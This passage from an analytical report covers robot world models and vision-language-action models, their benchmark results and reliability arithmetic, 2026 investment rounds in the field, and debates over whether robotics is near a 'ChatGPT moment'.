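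These results favour world action models, but they don't show that learning from video was the reason. Wang and colleagues decline to name an overall winner because the models they compared differ in training data, design and training settings. They also had an obvious interest in their own model doing well. The RoboDojo table didn't include newer VLAs such as π0.7. The robot also stopped whenever it needed new movements from OpenWAM-α, which took about 0.17 seconds to generate on a high-end gaming GPU. Such a pause matters much more when the robot is handling a moving object, such as a rolling can, than a still one, such as a bowl.

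### What happens when the conditions change

The result reverses in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a harder version of the LIBERO simulated tasks that changes the camera's position, the lighting, the background, the wording of the instructions and several other things. LingBot-VA beat π0.5 by 22.5 points on the real Franka arm, but *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists overall success rates on LIBERO-Plus of 69.5% for LingBot-VA and 85.7% for π0.5.

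Wang and colleagues' own results follow the same pattern, with some revealing exceptions.

| Model | What it predicts besides actions | Camera moved | Noisy image | Average of all seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-RobotManip (VLA) | Nothing | 87.2% | 97.7% | 89.0% |
| π0.5 (VLA) | Nothing | 78.4% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
| StarVLA (VLA) | Nothing | 52.5% | 73.0% | 74.1% |
| ABot-M0.5 (WAM) | Video | 70.5% | 75.5% | 83.4% |
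| ImageWAM (WAM) | One future image | 80.8% | 93.8% | 83.1% |
| Being-H0.7 (WAM) | Abstract features | 82.0% | 93.5% | 82.1% |
| OpenWAM-α (WAM) | Video | 33.8% | 39.8% | 69.2% |
| Fast-WAM (WAM) | Video | 16.4% | 37.7% | 51.5% |

OpenWAM-α scores 97.0% when the lighting changes, but it struggles with changes that affect most of the pixels at once. The researchers attribute this to a small error in interpreting the first image, which grows as the model predicts one frame after another. ImageWAM predicts only one future image, which gives errors less time to grow, and it does far better even though it had no general training on robot data.

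Being-H0.7 uses features from V-JEPA 2.1, a relative of the Meta models described earlier, so its results support LeCun's case against predicting pixels. The support is fairly weak because Being-H0.7 was also trained on far more recordings of single arms than OpenWAM-α was, and those recordings resemble the test. ABot-M0.5, a video-predicting model with a similar advantage, reached 83.4%.

StarVLA and Fast-WAM are the closest to a matched pair, because neither had general training on robot data before learning the test tasks. Fast-WAM did better in familiar conditions and StarVLA in unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues think that predicting video lets a model learn more from each recording, so it fits the training examples more closely, but that errors in the predicted video hurt its performance when the scene changes. This is plausible, but two models are a small sample, and they differ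 in more than their starting points.

Success rates also don't show how badly a robot failed. A robot that nearly reaches a cup and one that knocks over both the cup and the wine glass beside it are both counted as failures. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tracked how objects moved in simulated tests and found that world action models often brought the target object closer to its goal and disturbed nearby objects less. The study describes its evidence as "associative rather than causal", so something other than predicting the future could explain the difference.

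### Using a world model to check a VLA

Developers can combine the two. A VLA can propose several movements, and a world model can predict the result of each, much as the planner did with the three pushes of the cup. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested this with eight proposals at a time. The success rate over 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%, and it didn't fall on any task. An untrained predictor in the same role did worse than the VLA alone, so the improvement came from what the world model had learned, not just from having more options.

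To measure how much better the choices could have been, the researchers also let the simulator itself score the proposals on seven tasks, which is close to perfect foresight. The world model achieved 82% of the gain from the simulator's scoring. With new variants of familiar objects, the world model raised success from 25% to 49%. With entirely new objects or motions, success stayed near zero with or without it. The world model can only choose among eight proposals, so it can't help if all of them would fail.

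In this test, adding a good predictor helped only where the VLA already proposed some good actions, and that limit matters for the Journal's claim. If the main problem were that VLAs can't predict the results of their actions, the predictor should have helped most in unfamiliar situations. More varied demonstrations would probably help more with new objects than better predictions would.

### Can a chatbot control a robot?

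A stricter test of the claim about language models is to connect one to a robot without turning it into a VLA. In tests by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, language models mostly failed when they had to move the joints themselves, but they could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. With this kind of setup, a language model can give instructions such as "walk to the shelf" and leave the balancing and the angle of each knee to other software. Anthropic concludes that today's leading language models can't control a humanoid without such a controller, although newer ones are much better at adjusting their approach.

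Speed is another reason to divide the work. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post on an MIT website about letting language models operate robots, says that slow reasoning and internet delays leave long gaps between commands. These gaps hardly matter when the robot is told to fetch a plate from another room, but they matter a lot if the plate starts to slip. The author suspects these limits can be overcome but warns that the method may be less reliable than proven robotic systems where safety is at stake.

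### The Mercedes-Benz test

Google DeepMind divides the work in a similar way. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the new model the company's most capable VLA. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, it controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the overall job. The robot took metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

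This is the best evidence that a language-based robot model can do useful factory work, because the setting was real and factories pay people to do this job. But the Chinese site 凤凰网 notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the job took or the pace of the line. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the robot could keep up with a worker.

It's also unclear what counts as one success. If the 96% refers to a full container, the robot is nearly good enough for some factories. If it refers to a single bracket, a container that needs ten brackets would be filled correctly only about 66% of the time (0.96^10). The task also suited a robot, because the parts were rigid, the bins stayed in place and the robot repeated the same kind of movement, so the result is a poor guide to how it would do in a kitchen.

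The company also tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 real tasks in its laboratories, such as tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. 凤凰网 reports that success rates were 30–100% higher than the previous baseline, depending on the kind of task, and that the robot worked 20–30% faster. These increases are relative to the baseline, so a task that went from 20% to 40% would count as a 100% improvement even though the robot would still fail 60% of the time.

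### Where robots still fail

Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects the company's figures for Gemini Robotics 2, released in July. Some of the previous version's figures were low.

| Task for a humanoid with Gemini Robotics 2 | Success |
|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Pick something up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Pick something up from a table | 68.4% |
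| Pick something up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Close or open a zip-lock bag | 40% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | 32% |

The light bulb shows why contact is difficult. With the same hand and the same bulb, the robot scored 92% at unscrewing and 36% at screwing in. To unscrew a bulb, the hand only has to grip it and keep turning, but to screw one in, the robot has to line up two threads that its own fingers may be hiding from the camera, then turn the bulb without tilting it. Bags are hard because they change shape whenever the robot touches them.

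The dustpan, the charger and the mugs all require a robot to control where two things touch. DreamZero also had trouble with this kind of precision. Cameras and enough demonstrations can overcome some of these problems, as they did with the key and the peanut butter, but hundreds of demonstrations per task is a lot to collect for a household with hundreds of tasks.

New objects cause a different kind of failure. A VLA may identify an unfamiliar tool correctly and still produce the wrong movement. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), a study of how VLAs cope with change, reviews three ways of representing movements and finds an unstable link between understanding and control in all of them. This is the "grounding wall" that NVIDIA described on its blog, and it is the strongest argument for starting from video. But the LIBERO-Plus results show that models built on video can also fail when the camera is moved.

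Robots seem to handle unfamiliar rooms better than they used to. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. It followed many more of the instructions than the company's earlier models did. But people had to supply the steps, which makes the task much easier than if the robot had to work them out itself.

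Predicted video adds a source of error that an ordinary VLA doesn't have. A robot with a world action model may try to match a future that physics doesn't allow. π0.7 has a milder version of this problem when it uses generated pictures, so its developers included many of them in its training to teach it to work with imperfect ones.

A more accurate video model would help, but a video can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. Every frame may look perfect in a video of a hand lifting a full saucepan with one finger. The robot needs to predict that the saucepan would tip, which depends on weight and grip, and neither is visible in the image.

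### Why 98% isn't good enough

Useful jobs consist of many steps, and this is where high success rates become deceptive. Suppose that clearing a table takes 20 steps, such as grasping a plate or opening the dishwasher, and that the robot succeeds at each one 98% of the time. If a failure at one step doesn't affect the others, the chance of completing all 20 is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

or about 67%. The robot would fail at the job one evening in three. At 90% per step, which would look excellent in most of the tests above, it would finish only about 12% of the time. To clear the table 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time.

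Real failures often occur together. A robot that works poorly in evening light may fail at several steps in one night and none in the morning. For the same average failure rate, this makes perfect runs somewhat more common than calculated, though someone who always eats in the evening would still see more failures than average.

The best remedy is to let the robot try again. Suppose it notices every failure and gets one more attempt, also with a 98% chance of success. Each step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02). The chance of completing all 20 steps rises to more than 99%. This gain is far bigger than most changes to a model could deliver, which is why so many developers train robots on failures and recoveries.

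But the robot can't recover from some failures, such as dropping a glass that breaks. If it can recover from only half of its failures, the chance of clearing the table falls to about 81%. The robot also has to notice that something went wrong, which is hard when its own hand blocks the camera's view.

Proving that a robot is reliable takes far more testing than most researchers do. OpenWAM-α put the chilli in the drawer in 20 of 20 attempts, but a robot with a true success rate of only 86% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. A team would need about 150 successes in a row to show with the usual 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 98% of the time. It would need about 1,000 to show the 99.7% success rate that the table-clearing robot needs at every step, and someone would have to reset the plate after each attempt.

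## Who is investing, how much, and on what reasoning?

Venture capital firms are among the main investors, often in rounds of hundreds of millions of dollars, and they are mostly paying for sales they expect later. Skild AI, an American company that makes software for many kinds of robot, reports substantial revenue. Physical Intelligence, the developer of π0.7, had none in October 2026, when it was in talks at a valuation of about $20 billion. The investors expect robot models to become valuable once developers have put enough data and computing power into them, as happened with language models.

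### The main rounds

In a funding round, a company sells new shares, and their price implies a value for the whole company. The table groups the companies by what they mainly build. A dash means the reports named below give no figure.

| Main product | Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes and video | World Labs | Feb 2026 | $1 billion | – | – |
| Scenes and video | Decart | May 2026 | $300 million | – | – |
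| Scenes and video | Odyssey | 2026 | $310 million | – | – |
| Models that act | General Intuition | Oct 2025 | $133.7 million | – | Khosla Ventures, General Catalyst |
| Models that act | General Intuition | Jan 2026 | $320 million | $2.3 billion | Khosla Ventures |
| Models that act | General Intuition | Sept 2026 | $220 million | $6.2 billion | Valor Equity Partners |
| Models that act | Skild AI | Jan 2026 | – | $14 billion | – |
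| Models that act | Physical Intelligence | 2026 | – | $11.5 billion | – |
| Models that act | Generalist AI | June 2026 | $400 million | $2 billion | – |
| Models that act | Psibot | July 2026 | – | $1.48 billion | – |
| Models that act | Embo | Nov 2026 | $110 million | – | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Model, simulator and robot | Genesis AI | Nov 2026 | $500 million | $3.5 billion | Khosla Ventures, Premji Invest, Eclipse |
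| Robots | Humanoid | July 2026 | $152 million | $1.35 billion | – |
| Robot sensing | Lyte | Sept 2026 | $165 million | $1.6 billion | Maverick Silicon |

SiliconANGLE (2026) groups World Labs, Decart and Odyssey with General Intuition in one "world model field", although General Intuition's main product is a model that acts. The 2026 rounds with known amounts total about $3.5 billion, of which the three companies that mainly generate scenes or video received $1.6 billion, or 46%. Their true share is probably lower, because the total leaves out Skild AI and Physical Intelligence, whose valuations suggest large rounds. Even so, counting all "world model" funding as money for robots would considerably overstate investment in robots.

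The category can be even broader. The venture firm Kindred Ventures has invested in Overworld, which builds game worlds. Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026), an Associated Press story, counts two of the firm's other investments as world-model companies: Causal Labs, which forecasts weather, and Extropic, which designs chips. The story gives no amount for Overworld or for LeCun's AMI Labs, so neither is in the table.

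The companies that build models for robots also differ from one another. Generalist AI, which raised $400 million at a $2 billion valuation (Dotson, 2026, *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence*), starts from neither a language model nor a video model. It trained its GEN-1 model from scratch on more than half a million hours of physical interaction, recorded mainly by people wearing cheap sensors, according to *Frontier Systems for the Physical World* (Hsu, 2026). Genesis AI is harder to classify because it makes a model, a simulator, a robot called Eno, human-sized robotic hands and a glove for recording data (Voss, 2026, *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning*).

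Shanghai-based Psibot is the only Chinese company in the table. Its valuation, reported in Dina's *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'* (2026), is about a tenth of Skild AI's. The last two companies depend mainly on robots selling. Humanoid wants to put human-like robots into factories, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026). Lyte helps robots sense their surroundings, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Lyte lève 165 millions de dollars pour améliorer la perception environnementale* (2026).

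### How General Intuition's valuation tripled

When General Intuition raised its seed round in October 2025, it had plans for game features and search-and-rescue drones (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company closed its next round, of $320 million, in January 2026 but didn't announce it until June, according to Pascoe (2026) in *Dutch AI firm General Intuition raises $320 million in new round*. Many reports date the round to June, when the $2.3 billion valuation was already five months old.

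On August 24, a day after Mims's column was online, Axios (2026) reported that the company was in talks at $6 billion "pre-money", meaning before the new investment. Adding the $220 million that it raised gives the $6.2 billion announced on September 29. The portion of a company that new investors receive is

portion sold = amount invested / valuation after the round

The January investors received about 14% of General Intuition, and the September investors received about 3.5%. The company's value nearly tripled on paper because a few investors agreed on a price for that 3.5%. They may well be right, but their purchase is weaker evidence for the new valuation than a larger one would be.

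General Intuition is spending most of its January funding on computing power. i-SCOOP reports that the company rents it from CoreWeave to train the next version of its model. De Witte told GamesBeat that "GPUs are expensive" and that it makes sense to reserve them for long periods. The September funding is for hiring in New York and Europe, according to Mobilegamer.biz. The company had 25 employees in June, which works out to a valuation of $92 million per employee.

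### What the investors expect

Companies that make robot models hope to train one model and sell it for use on many kinds of robot. In simplified form,

cost per robot = F / N + c

where F is the cost of training the model and N is the number of robots that use it. The last term, c, covers whatever somebody has to pay again for every robot, such as fine-tuning, support and computing. Bessemer Venture Partners' *Can world models unlock general purpose robotics?* (2026) puts the largest training runs at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. If F is $100 million, training costs $100,000 per robot when 1,000 robots use the model, but only $100 when a million do.

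The argument works only if c is small. A chatbot company can add a customer with almost no extra work, but a robot's owner may have to record demonstrations, fine-tune the model and test the result on its own machines. Physical Intelligence acknowledges the problem, saying that construction, surgery and warehouse automation "each requires an entire company" (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). It supplies the model and leaves those jobs to its customers. Similarly, De Witte told i-SCOOP that General Intuition won't build a self-driving car company but will make it ten times easier for somebody else to build one. Both plans shift much of c to the customer, who must still find the robot worth the total cost.

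Hsu, who writes for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, expects profits to move from the makers of robots' mechanical parts to the owners of models, training systems and data. Seven months later, the firm led Embo's funding round, which gave it a financial interest in this prediction. Hsu concedes that reliability is still the main obstacle to putting robots to work.

Vinod Khosla goes further in the statement GamesBeat published with the $320 million round. He predicts that large action models "will produce several of the most valuable companies in AI" and says General Intuition "is built to lead them". His firm led that round, so he would profit if others agreed. Khosla Ventures has since invested in Genesis AI, which is building its own robot, and Embo, which trains on internet video. These companies may compete for some of the same customers, which suggests the firm is more confident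 in the category than in any one way of building the models.

**Cheaper data.** Robot companies can't download billions of examples of robots at work the way language model developers could download text. Bessemer estimates that the industry's spending on robot data will pass $3 billion within two years. It argues that world models can learn how objects behave from ordinary video, and would then need expensive recordings only to learn how a particular robot works. Hsu similarly argues that if developers can simulate practice instead of collecting it with people and hardware, its cost should fall as computing gets cheaper.

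The argument is sensible, but Bessemer's evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. The firm cites V-JEPA 2's 80% success rate at picking and placing without mentioning that this was for cups alone, or that people had supplied photographs of the intermediate steps. It also cites Dreamer 4's diamonds in Minecraft but leaves out how rarely the agent found them. Bessemer is hardly neutral, since its essay ends by inviting founders to email three colleagues.

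Investors may also be paying for data that rivals can't easily copy. General Intuition rejected a $500 million bid from OpenAI for its gaming video data, according to *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026). De Witte wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Takahashi that the leading models in robotics have trained on less than 1% of the action data available to his company. The bid is some evidence that the clips are valuable, but the September valuation was more than 12 times the bid. Medal's players can also opt out of having their clips used for training, so the supply isn't guaranteed.

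**The precedent of language models.** Bessemer compares today's hand-built simulators to the grammar rules that linguists once wrote for computers, which became obsolete when models learned language from the internet. Hsu sees signs that robot models are starting to improve with more computing power, as language models did between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Investors who backed language models early did very well and understandably want to find a similar opportunity.

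Bessemer itself points out a gap in the comparison. Language models had the internet to learn from, but video doesn't record force or touch. Bessemer also mentions studies in which larger video models still failed to learn basic physical laws because they had picked up patterns in the pixels instead. More computing power will probably make the models better, but investors can't tell from the history of language models how much better, or whether the result will be reliable enough to sell.

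### What the models cost to run

According to Bessemer, NVIDIA trained Cosmos on 10,000 of its H100 processors for three months. That is about 22 million processor-hours, which would cost about $43 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, excluding salaries and failed experiments. General Intuition has raised more than $650 million, enough for about 15 such runs if it spent the money on nothing else.

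Running the finished model can also be expensive. A language model can answer dozens of people at once on one chip, but a world model that generates live video needs at least one processor for each user. Bessemer puts the cost at roughly $100 per hour for Genie 3, citing a single unnamed industry source, and at several dollars per hour for Odyssey's more advanced model. A robot working two eight-hour shifts 250 days a year runs for 4,000 hours. At $100 per hour, its world model would cost $400,000 a year, which few employers would pay. At $3 per hour, it would cost $12,000, much less than a worker's wages in most rich countries.

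This cost matters most for robots that predict video while they work, rather than those whose policies were only trained in a world model. Prices may also fall quickly. Bessemer says the cost of running language models fell about a thousandfold in three years, and Decart says it has made video generation 400 times cheaper.

### Revenue, pilots and paying customers

Skild AI has the best revenue figure. It reported a run rate of $100 million ten months after launch, according to *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain* (Popa, 2026). A run rate projects recent revenue over a year, so Skild could report this figure after earning about $8.3 million in one month. The run rate would fall if a large customer left. Skild's January valuation of $14 billion is 140 times the run rate.

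The company had hundreds of robots running in factories in August, according to *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026), which draws on an interview with co-founder Abhinav Gupta. If there were fewer than 1,000 robots and they produced all of the revenue, they would bring in an average of more than $100,000 each per year. That seems high for software alone, so some of the money may come from equipment or development work.

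Skild AI's revenue probably came mainly from products older than S1, its newest model, which the company says can learn a task from a single video. *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026) reports that the company had tested S1 at NVIDIA's factory in Houston but was planning its real-world deployment for 2027. The revenue is still a good sign for the business, but it isn't evidence that factories will pay for a robot that learns from one video.

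Physical Intelligence, at the other extreme, had no revenue, according to Bloomberg's sources, whom Dina cites. The sources also said that the trial service the company opened on October 13 had increased investors' interest. The trial has users with real jobs, including the wheel loader in Utah. But investors were discussing a near doubling of the valuation about two weeks after the trial opened, too soon to know how many users would become paying customers.

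General Intuition is also at an early stage. According to i-SCOOP, its first customers want to test robots in a digital copy of a factory floor, run humanlike characters in games and send four-legged robots into dangerous places. Only the last use requires the model to control a physical robot. In June the company planned to release a product by late summer or early autumn. *General Intuition Closed a $220 Million Round at a $6.2 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that at the end of September the company was testing a commercial version with a limited set of customers and had opened a waiting list.

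Sacra's *Valuation Outpacing Robotics Revenue* describes General Intuition as being in a "financing race against physics". The company has to produce models that can handle poor lighting, delays, noisy sensors and unexpected objects before investors lose patience. Selling to game developers and simulation companies could give it more time, but wouldn't show whether gameplay can replace enough robot data to justify its valuation.

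### NVIDIA's free models

A start-up that sells a world model also has to compete with free, openly released ones such as NVIDIA's Cosmos and Meta's V-JEPA 2. NVIDIA can afford to give models away because it sells the chips developers need to train and run them. If free models bring more companies into robotics, NVIDIA can sell more chips, whichever company builds the best robot.

This competition is hardest on companies that sell simulated worlds. Sacra's *World Model as Training Gym* describes Cosmos and Omniverse, NVIDIA's simulation platform, as tools for generating training data, predicting outcomes and testing policies. It concludes that the value often lies more in the trained robot behaviour and the work around it than in the simulator. Companies that sell policies have only a little protection, since NVIDIA has also released GR00T N1, a policy for humanoids.

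Free models help start-ups too. A small team can adapt an existing video model, as university researchers did to build OpenWAM, instead of paying tens of millions of dollars to train its own. But rivals can do the same, so a company also needs something that is hard to copy, such as its own data, robots already at work or customers who would find it expensive to switch.

NVIDIA has also invested in Embo, and its rival AMD has backed Odyssey and is taking in World Labs. The start-ups spend much of their money on computing, which gives chipmakers a reason to invest that a pension fund does not have. Their investment is therefore weaker evidence that the robots will be profitable than the same sum from an investor with nothing to sell to the start-ups.

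### Researchers who have moved

Engineers are moving to world-model companies, but not all of the best-known examples changed fields. Castricato did, leaving a doctorate on language models to found Overworld. LeCun was already working on world models at Meta and continues that work at AMI Labs.

*Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed* (Faisal, 2026) names Embo's founders as Danijar Hafner and Wilson Yan. They also changed employers, leaving Google DeepMind, where they were first and second authors on the Dreamer 4 paper. Embo (2026) plans to train one model from scratch on internet video, fine-tune it on experience from its own humanoids and improve it through reinforcement learning. Its staff have worked at Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA's Cosmos project, and have built systems for training models across 70,000 GPUs. Dreamer 4's main experiments didn't include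 a robot policy, so investors are paying largely for the team's record and for a method not yet proven on hardware.

Physical Intelligence drew its founders from Google DeepMind, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, in 2024. General Intuition hired the researchers behind DIAMOND, IRIS and other earlier world models, and behind GAIA-2, which generates driving video. Most of these people were already specialists before the investment came. Their moves show that investors will now fund work that used to depend on universities and large companies, but they are weak evidence that researchers are abandoning language models. Among them, Castricato has most clearly switched from language models, but his company is making games.

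### Since August 2026

Since Mims's column, Lyte, General Intuition, Genesis AI and Embo have together announced $995 million in funding. Two smaller companies have raised another $57 million. Physicl, a Paris start-up that makes 3D training data, raised $10 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Paris start-up Physicl raises $10M to make training data for physical AI*). Humyn Labs, which works on the gap between AI training and real robots, raised $47 million (Dotson, 2026, *Humyn Labs raises $47M to bridge the gap between AI training*).

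Over the same period, shares tied to AI fell sharply. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5%. Investment in robotics continued, and four of the six companies announced or closed their rounds after that date, for a total of $667 million.

It may still have affected prices. General Intuition's January round took six to eight weeks to close. If Genesis AI's took as long, its investors started negotiating in late September or early October, well before the worst of the market's decline, and may have agreed on the $3.5 billion valuation by then. Venture firms also usually invest from funds they have already raised, so a bad month on the stock market doesn't immediately leave them short of money. Some of General Intuition's September investors, such as the hedge fund Point72, also trade public shares and may become cautious sooner.

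Start-ups could still raise large sums at the beginning of December. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) counts 30 notable deals worth $9.5 billion in the week to December 5, but that total covers every kind of start-up. Physical Intelligence's funding round would be a better test for robotics. At the end of October, investors were still negotiating to put in at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. A final valuation close to that would suggest that the fall in AI shares has barely reduced what investors will pay for a robotics company without revenue.

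## Is robotics close to its ChatGPT moment?

Robotics is probably not close to its ChatGPT moment if the phrase means that huge numbers of people suddenly start using robots. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch in late 2022, according to a UBS report cited in OODA Loop's *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment*. Robots can't spread that fast, because somebody has to build each one. If the phrase means a technical breakthrough that lets robots do most ordinary jobs in unfamiliar places, a few years is a reasonable guess. But many of the people making that guess sell robots or the chips that run them. Fortune (2026) points out that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2025 that the moment was "around the corner" and a year later that it was "nearly here".

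Robotics has, at best, partial equivalents of four big advantages that ChatGPT had. ChatGPT's developers had abundant text to train on, and they could predict that larger models would do better. They could deliver the product cheaply to people who already owned a phone or computer, and those people could tolerate its mistakes.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the data shortage comes from Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap*, an editorial in the journal *Science Robotics*. Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings,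 which many robots had collected in less than a year. So

waiting time = (data needed − data available) / data collected per year = (100,000 − 1) / 1 ≈ 100,000 years

This estimate treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot recordings and assumes a robot needs as much data as a vision-language model. It counts only video with matching motor commands and assumes a fixed rate of collection. Goldberg uses the figure to show the size of the problem, but still expects general-purpose robots eventually.

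The weakest assumption is the fixed rate of data collection. Generalist AI's half a million hours of recordings come to about 57 years. If developers doubled that total every year, they would reach 100,000 years of data in about 11 years. Goldberg might not count these recordings, since most come from people wearing sensors rather than from robots. If developers started from one year of robot data and doubled it every year, they would reach 100,000 years in about 17 years.

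The amount of data needed is also uncertain, partly because a model doesn't have to learn everything from robot recordings. A VLA, for example, can identify a fridge before it is trained on any. De Witte estimates that General Intuition needs a hundredth to a tenth of a large language model's data, which would be 1,000 to 10,000 years by Goldberg's measure.

Video and games could supply some of it. Goldberg puts YouTube at about 35,000 years of video. Latent Space's *World Models & General Intuition* (2025) gives 3.8 billion clips for Medal. At an assumed 30 seconds each, that is about 3,600 years. If each hour of this material is worth t hours of robot recordings, then

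useful data = robot recordings + t × (video + gameplay)

| Source | If t = 100% | If t = 10% | If t = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 35,000 years | 3,500 years | 350 years |
| Medal | 3,600 years | 360 years | 36 years |
| Both | 38,600 years | 3,860 years | 386 years |

Even with perfect transfer, the two sources would fill less than 40% of Goldberg's gap. But at a transfer rate of 1%, they would still be worth almost seven times as much as Generalist AI's recordings. If de Witte's lowest estimate of 1,000 years is right, a rate of about 2.6% would be enough.

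The published experiments with game data can't give a value for t, because they compared success rates with and without gameplay and didn't measure how many hours of robot recordings the gameplay replaced. The value of t must also depend on the task. Goldberg thinks internet video is unreliable for learning to handle objects, because software can't recover precise finger movements from a flat picture. That limitation matters less for a clip of someone running through a building.

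In Sources' *A new bet on what comes after LLMs*, de Witte said early offers to buy the company were tempting mainly because the team didn't understand "what we were sitting on". Google DeepMind had already published a paper showing that game data could teach an AI system to navigate a 3D environment. The offers persuaded de Witte that clips from tens of thousands of games could support a model for the real world. The Latent Space interview describes moving from games to real-world video and then to robots. The variety of the clips is an advantage, but it doesn't supply the missing finger movements.

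Goldberg would rather collect data from robots already in commercial use. Ambi's machines recorded 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Waymo's driverless taxis also record data as they drive. Both companies combine trained models with conventional engineering, which uses separate modules for tasks such as path planning so that engineers can test and repair each one. This approach makes the robots reliable enough to sell, and the data they record helps them learn related skills, as when Ambi went from sorting packages to stacking them.

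At Ambi's average of 5.5 years of data per year, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years, but a large fleet would be much faster. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in November that the company might make tens of thousands of robots a year, according to 凤凰网. If 30,000 robots each recorded eight hours of work a day, they would produce 10,000 years of data a year.

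They would need varied work to do, though, and Wang wants to wait until robots generalise better before deploying them on a large scale. Goldberg wants to deploy them first so that they can gather the data needed to generalise, which is also the strategy of the company he co-founded. Goldberg's order seems more practical, at least for jobs like parcel sorting, where the objects vary but the surroundings don't.

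### Brooks's objection about touch

More data won't help much if it is the wrong kind. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks argues that companies are using the wrong kind when they train humanoids on video of people's hands. Brooks has spent decades building robots, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

Brooks starts the argument with three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. He points out that engineers first prepared the data for these systems, which people often describe as learning everything from raw data. Speech systems typically cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering that preserve what a listener needs. Image networks keep neighbouring pixels together and recognise a cat in the same way wherever it appears in the picture.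 Language models receive text already divided into words and parts of words.

In each case, people already knew how to record the signal, store it and reproduce it for somebody else. They have no comparable technology for touch, and a video of a hand doesn't record what the hand feels. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure, for example, and others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

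Brooks's evidence includes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

However, she does light the match. The experiment suggests that touch greatly affects speed and reliability, but not that the task is impossible without it. But she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, which a robot trained on video doesn't have.

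Brooks cites fifteen challenges devised by a colleague, Benjie Holson, as examples of what humanoids can't do. Robots with only cameras soon completed some of them, including the key and peanut-butter tasks. These results are a better reply to Brooks because they weaken his claim that visual data alone can't possibly be enough, at least for individual tasks with hundreds of demonstrations. They don't show that cameras are enough for general dexterity, his main subject.

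Researchers can also start to record touch. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which a person's hand movements control a robot hand mounted about 10 centimetres away. Sensors record what the robot's fingers touch, and the person feels some of the force at the joints. Such recordings will be scarce for a long time because, unlike YouTube videos, they require special equipment.

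Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. A policy turns current sensor readings into an immediate action, whereas a person often follows a plan and uses touch to adjust it. The newer systems π0.7 and V-JEPA 2-AC partly address this by planning ahead, but neither uses fingertip sensations to adjust its plan.

Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. His forecast covers only humanoids. Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors. Some investors have asked why it uses wheels.

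### Do robots improve predictably with scale?

Supporters of the analogy think robotics has found its method and mainly needs to scale it up. Jim Fan of NVIDIA gave a talk on robotics following the path of language models at an April event described in Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). Language models were first trained to predict huge amounts of text, then fine-tuned on examples of good answers, and then trained with reinforcement learning. Robotics developers can follow similar steps with video, demonstrations and practice.

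Embo's co-founder Danijar Hafner makes the same case in 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026). Hafner says the method exists and now needs data, computing power, scaling and careful refinement, as language models did. The article also quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who complains that whenever AI does something badly, people say a world model will fix it.

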